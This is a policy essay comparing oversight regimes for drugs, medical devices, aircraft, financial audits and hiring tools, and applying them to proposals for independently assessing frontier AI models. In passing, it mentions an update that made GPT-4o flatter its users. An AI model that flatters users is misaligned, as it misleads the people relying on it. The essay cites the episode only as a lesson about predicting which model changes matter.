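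Fee income doesn't protect an agency from political decisions about its staff. The FDA filled 24 of its promised new posts in fiscal 2025, compared with 100 the year before. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* reports that the agency's two main review centres lost nearly 1,000 people in the last quarter alone, but that review times have not suffered so far.

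A drug is a fixed substance with a stated use, and the company and the FDA agree that clinical trials are the main evidence. A frontier model has no fixed use, can change weekly, and has no equivalent of a clinical trial. A standard review of a novel drug takes about a year from submission, during which a developer with six releases a year would have replaced its model several times.

The FDA's way of handling changes is easier to copy. Companies that want to add a use for a drug or change how they make it submit a "supplement" instead of starting again. In fiscal 2025 they filed 280 supplements about uses and effectiveness alone. For AI, somebody would have to predict which changes are minor, and OpenAI got that wrong with an update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

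### Medical devices in the European Union

In Europe, a manufacturer can't sell a higher-risk medical device without a certificate from a notified body. Notified bodies are private organisations that national authorities approve and manufacturers choose and pay. The French company PIP held such a certificate while it sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone. After that scandal, the EU passed a stricter regulation in 2017 that required notified bodies to qualify again and manufacturers to get new certificates, even for devices already on sale.

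The EU's medical device reviewers couldn't keep up with applications under its new rules. When the European Commission proposed a delay in January 2023, only 36 reviewing organizations, called notified bodies, had qualified. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, and about 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. The EU then moved the deadline from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the others. Enforcing the original deadline would have taken useful devices away from hospitals, but the extension kept devices on sale under the older, weaker rules for years longer than planned.

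The EU raised the standard for reviewers and the demand for reviews at the same time. AI law could repeat this mistake. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at specialised bodies that evaluate frontier AI for safety. The EU's Code of Practice requires outside evaluation only if a company can find a qualified assessor, so a shortage of assessors leads to less scrutiny rather than delays.

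Private reviewers can handle very many products when the standards are settled. Brundage and colleagues cite UL, a testing organisation whose safety mark goes on 22 billion products a year. A laboratory can test one kettle against a written standard, and the factory can then make a million identical copies. Copies of an AI model are also identical, but the developer may change the model the following week, and no equivalent standard exists to test it against.

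### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few experts to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees, who know the design better than any official, do it on the agency's behalf. The FAA delegated more over time, until Boeing was certifying 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX itself, according to Brundage and colleagues. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software had reacted to a faulty sensor reading by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

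In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA reported "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Managers often overruled technical experts to keep to the company's timetable. In 2020 Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

Commercial flying in rich countries is still exceptionally safe, so delegating safety checks can work. Delegation is dangerous when the regulator hands over so much that it loses the expertise to check the results, or when the employees doing the checks have reason not to report problems.

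AI developers already do most of their own testing, with less supervision than Boeing had, and no assessor could take over all of it. A regulator could at least repeat a sample of the most important tests and survey the staff who run them. Someone also has to act on the answers, because the Boeing surveys found the pressure on staff and that alone did not stop it.

An aircraft type may fly for decades, which makes several years of certification tolerable. After a crash, investigators can study the wreckage and flight recorders. Harm from an AI model can be much harder to trace, so regulators would learn later, if at all, that they had been wrong to delegate a review.

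### Financial audit

A company listed on a US stock exchange must pay an accounting firm to audit its accounts every year. The auditor sees confidential records and publishes an opinion that investors can rely on, and proposals for private AI auditors describe roughly the same arrangement. The client's payments can compromise that opinion. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a dispute over the accounts could have lost Andersen the consulting work as well as the audit.

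After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors and inspects their work. Its inspectors reported that in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023, up from 34% in 2021, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate fell to 39% in 2024, when it was 20% at the four largest American firms. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a deficient audit doesn't mean the accounts are wrong.

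These results are still poor for a profession that has had agreed standards for decades. A new AI auditing profession would probably do worse at first, and nobody would know how much worse without inspections.

A supervisor can also become less strict. The PCAOB got a new board in 2025 and took fewer enforcement actions than in 2024, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. In June 2026 it proposed dropping some quality control rules from 2024, including one that required the largest auditors to have an outside expert evaluate their controls, according to Corso's (2026) *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

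Credit ratings are a more extreme case of the same conflict. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade packages of loans. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes how a bank that didn't get the top grade could go to a more compliant agency. The government had certified the agencies, but the penalties they faced came years later and were too small to threaten them, so they had little reason to risk losing business by being strict.

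Cotra pointed out that AI assessors lack the agreed standards that accountants have. Assessors also have to predict what a model will do, while accountants check the records of a past year. A supervisor may therefore find it harder to prove that an assessment was bad than that an audit was.

### Automated hiring tools in New York City

Local Law 144 is the closest of these examples to AI in subject. Since July 2023 New York City has enforced a rule that an employer may not use certain automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The main measure is the impact ratio:

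impact ratio = selection rate for a group / selection rate for the most-selected group

If a tool passes 30% of male applicants and 24% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt. Some employers may not have used automated hiring tools. The law also covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does.

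Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors had found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The city relied largely on complaints, which job applicants can hardly make about a tool they don't know exists, and it had received only two in about two years.

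Frontier developers are fewer and better known than New York's employers, so a regulator could list them and check each one. But if developers can decide for themselves whether a model counts as "frontier", they can avoid the requirement the same way employers could. The hiring law's test was also unusually easy to enforce, because calculating the impact ratio takes one division. No comparably simple measure exists for a model's ability to help build a weapon.

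### Four proposals for AI

The main proposals for AI differ in who does the work, who pays and who chooses the assessor.

| Proposal | Who assesses | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditors under a public supervisor | Accredited companies and non-profits | Undecided; at present developers and donors | Usually the developer, under standard terms |
| Clearinghouse | Accredited private auditors | Developers that opt in, through a pool | The clearinghouse |
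| Federally funded research centres | Non-profit centres under government contract | The federal government | The government |
| Government testing alone | Government staff | Taxpayers, or compulsory fees | The government |

### Private auditors under a public supervisor

Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. The government would approve its standards, but the body could pay more than government salaries. To inspect an audit, it could give a second auditor the same access and compare the two auditors' conclusions. Several governments could appoint board members, and many of them should come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

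As in Illinois, lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit, and their fees could not depend on the result. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. That limit would be hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few clients. A firm that earned its income equally from the five leading developers would get 20% from each.

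Brundage and colleagues recognized the danger in letting developers pay their auditors but had not settled on an alternative. They listed insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry levy as possible payers, and wanted progress by the end of 2026. They also proposed training academic researchers to enlarge the pool of auditors, and giving auditors limited legal protection so that fear of lawsuits doesn't keep them from auditing the riskiest systems.

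Financial auditing provides better evidence for supervising auditors than for relying on auditors alone. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, and inspectors still find serious gaps in the audits. But the public can learn from inspections how often audits fall short, and nobody provides this information for AI assessments yet. The US audit supervisor, the PCAOB, was created only after a disaster, so supervision of AI audits would probably have to start along with the audits.

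Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a version that relies more on competition. The government sets the safety outcomes, and licensed "independent verification organisations" compete to check whether companies meet them. Developers who opt in get a trusted mark and more legal certainty. Fathom, a non-profit that doesn't take corporate donations, has promoted this model for two years.

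Scholl objects that such organisations would compete on speed and cost, as the rating agencies did, and do the minimum that the government requires. He also thinks some customers would prefer a developer with a lenient verifier, because some of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. The objection is strong as long as the developer picks the verifier. A government could withdraw lenient verifiers' licences, but only if it discovered their mistakes in time.

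California has begun to build this system. In September 2026 the governor signed one law on standards for verification organisations and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A registry makes evaluators easier to find, but they would still depend on developers for access to their models.

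### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a federal clearinghouse to address this conflict. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. An auditor that reached an unwelcome conclusion would still be paid, and the developer couldn't choose a friendlier auditor next time. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled funding, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

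The FDA's pooled fees are evidence that a system like this can raise money and hire people. Level 1 audits of all 110 AI releases in the earlier illustration would cost only about 2–5% of what the FDA collected in drug fees in fiscal 2025. But drug companies must pay the FDA to sell in the United States. An opt-in pool, like other voluntary schemes, could miss the least careful developers.

Scholl notes that auditors assigned at random no longer have to compete, so they have less reason to improve their methods. The clearinghouse could reduce this problem by giving more work to auditors whose conclusions hold up when a second team checks them. But the clearinghouse would need a reliable way to score auditors, which would be hard to develop for rare dangers.

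Competitors that pay into a joint fund may also face antitrust problems. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests an independent manager for the fund, as an earlier AI safety fund had, and clear criteria for who qualifies as an assessor.

Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of the president. Yet the clearinghouse that would accredit and pay those auditors would also be federal. A president who could pressure an agency could probably pressure the clearinghouse too, so the law governing it would have to make its leaders hard to remove.

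### Federally funded research centres

Non-profit research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute work for the US government under long-term contracts. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of these centres to assess frontier models under Executive Order 14409. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. The agencies would still make the final decision.

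This would give the government a second opinion fairly quickly. Liu accepts that another assessor adds time and cost, but considers both manageable because the centres already exist. But the centres' experience is mainly in AI and cybersecurity, and a biological assessment would need other specialists.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new centre under the Commerce Department that would develop ways to measure AI models. It could compete with industry for staff more easily than an ordinary government office can. The FDA's staff losses show why that matters, though a contract centre can lose staff just as quickly if its sponsor cuts its funding.

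These centres are independent of developers but not of the government that pays them. They would be a good check on an agency's technical mistakes. They would be less useful if officials wanted to hide or soften a result, unless their contracts let them publish at least a summary.

### Government testing alone

The FDA is the best evidence that a government can review a whole industry's products before they reach the public. It charges compulsory fees, employs thousands of staff and can refuse approval. The American AI testing centre has a budget of less than 1% of what the FDA spends on drug review, and it has no power to block a release.

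*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argues that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight, especially if the companies under review help to design it. Hatheway also notes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to industry, which offers pay that universities can't match. Governments also struggle to compete with that pay, but a well-funded public body can still recruit a large technical staff, as the UK's AI Security Institute has done.

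Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes that government agencies choose the risks to test for, hire private evaluators to build and run the tests, and interpret the results themselves. This division of labour is sensible, because agencies know about weapons and private firms can build tests faster. Scale, which sells this kind of evaluation and would benefit, thinks the work could start at once without a new law or agency. Without a new law, though, developers could still refuse access to their models.

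Government testing also puts one authority in charge, so a single decision can suppress or distort every assessment. Having private assessors repeat some of the tests would reduce that risk, but the government would then no longer be the only tester.

### The case against mandatory review

The FDA's early record is the best evidence that prior review can cause harmful delay. Patients in other countries got many new medicines before Americans did, and some Americans must have suffered as a result. Delay can also keep useful AI from people, as the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 did.

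Much of the FDA's delay came from understaffing, since reviews became far quicker once the agency had more money. A well-staffed AI review could take only weeks. A developer with six releases a year and a 30-day review for each would have a model under review for about half the year, but each model would be only a month late, and the developer could work on the next one during the review. A 12-month review would be unworkable for most models, and an understaffed assessor could easily take that long.

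Small developers would find the cost harder to bear. Level 1 audits would cost a company with four releases a year about $1.2–2.4 million annually. Large companies can spread this over far more revenue, and they have lawyers and safety staff to handle the paperwork. Mandatory review could therefore protect the leading companies from competition, especially if they help write the standards.

Most of the money in the fee system for medicines comes from annual charges on products already on sale. An AI levy based on revenue could similarly help pay for small developers' assessments. Quick checks for less capable models would lower the cost further.

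A legal requirement can also make assessments worse. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only to satisfy the law. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, thinks strong requirements prevent testing that is only for show. New York's hiring law supports O'Shaughnessy's worry, but it was weak and had little enforcement. The FDA's record fits Bauer-Kahan's view better, as its reviewers regularly send applications back.

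Foreign competition is a harder problem, because if one country delays its own developers, users may turn to models from countries that don't. For models sold as a service, a government with a large market can apply the same rule to foreign and domestic developers. Chinese companies such as Akeso and Dizal went through FDA review to get drugs approved in fiscal 2025 because they wanted American customers. The EU's AI rules also cover foreign providers in its market.

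This doesn't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download from abroad. Mandatory review in the United States could delay an American open model while a similar Chinese one spread freely, with little gain in safety. Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio, but it doesn't bind developers. Until the main producing countries have similar rules, governments can do little about foreign open models beyond testing them quickly and issuing warnings like the one on Kimi K3.
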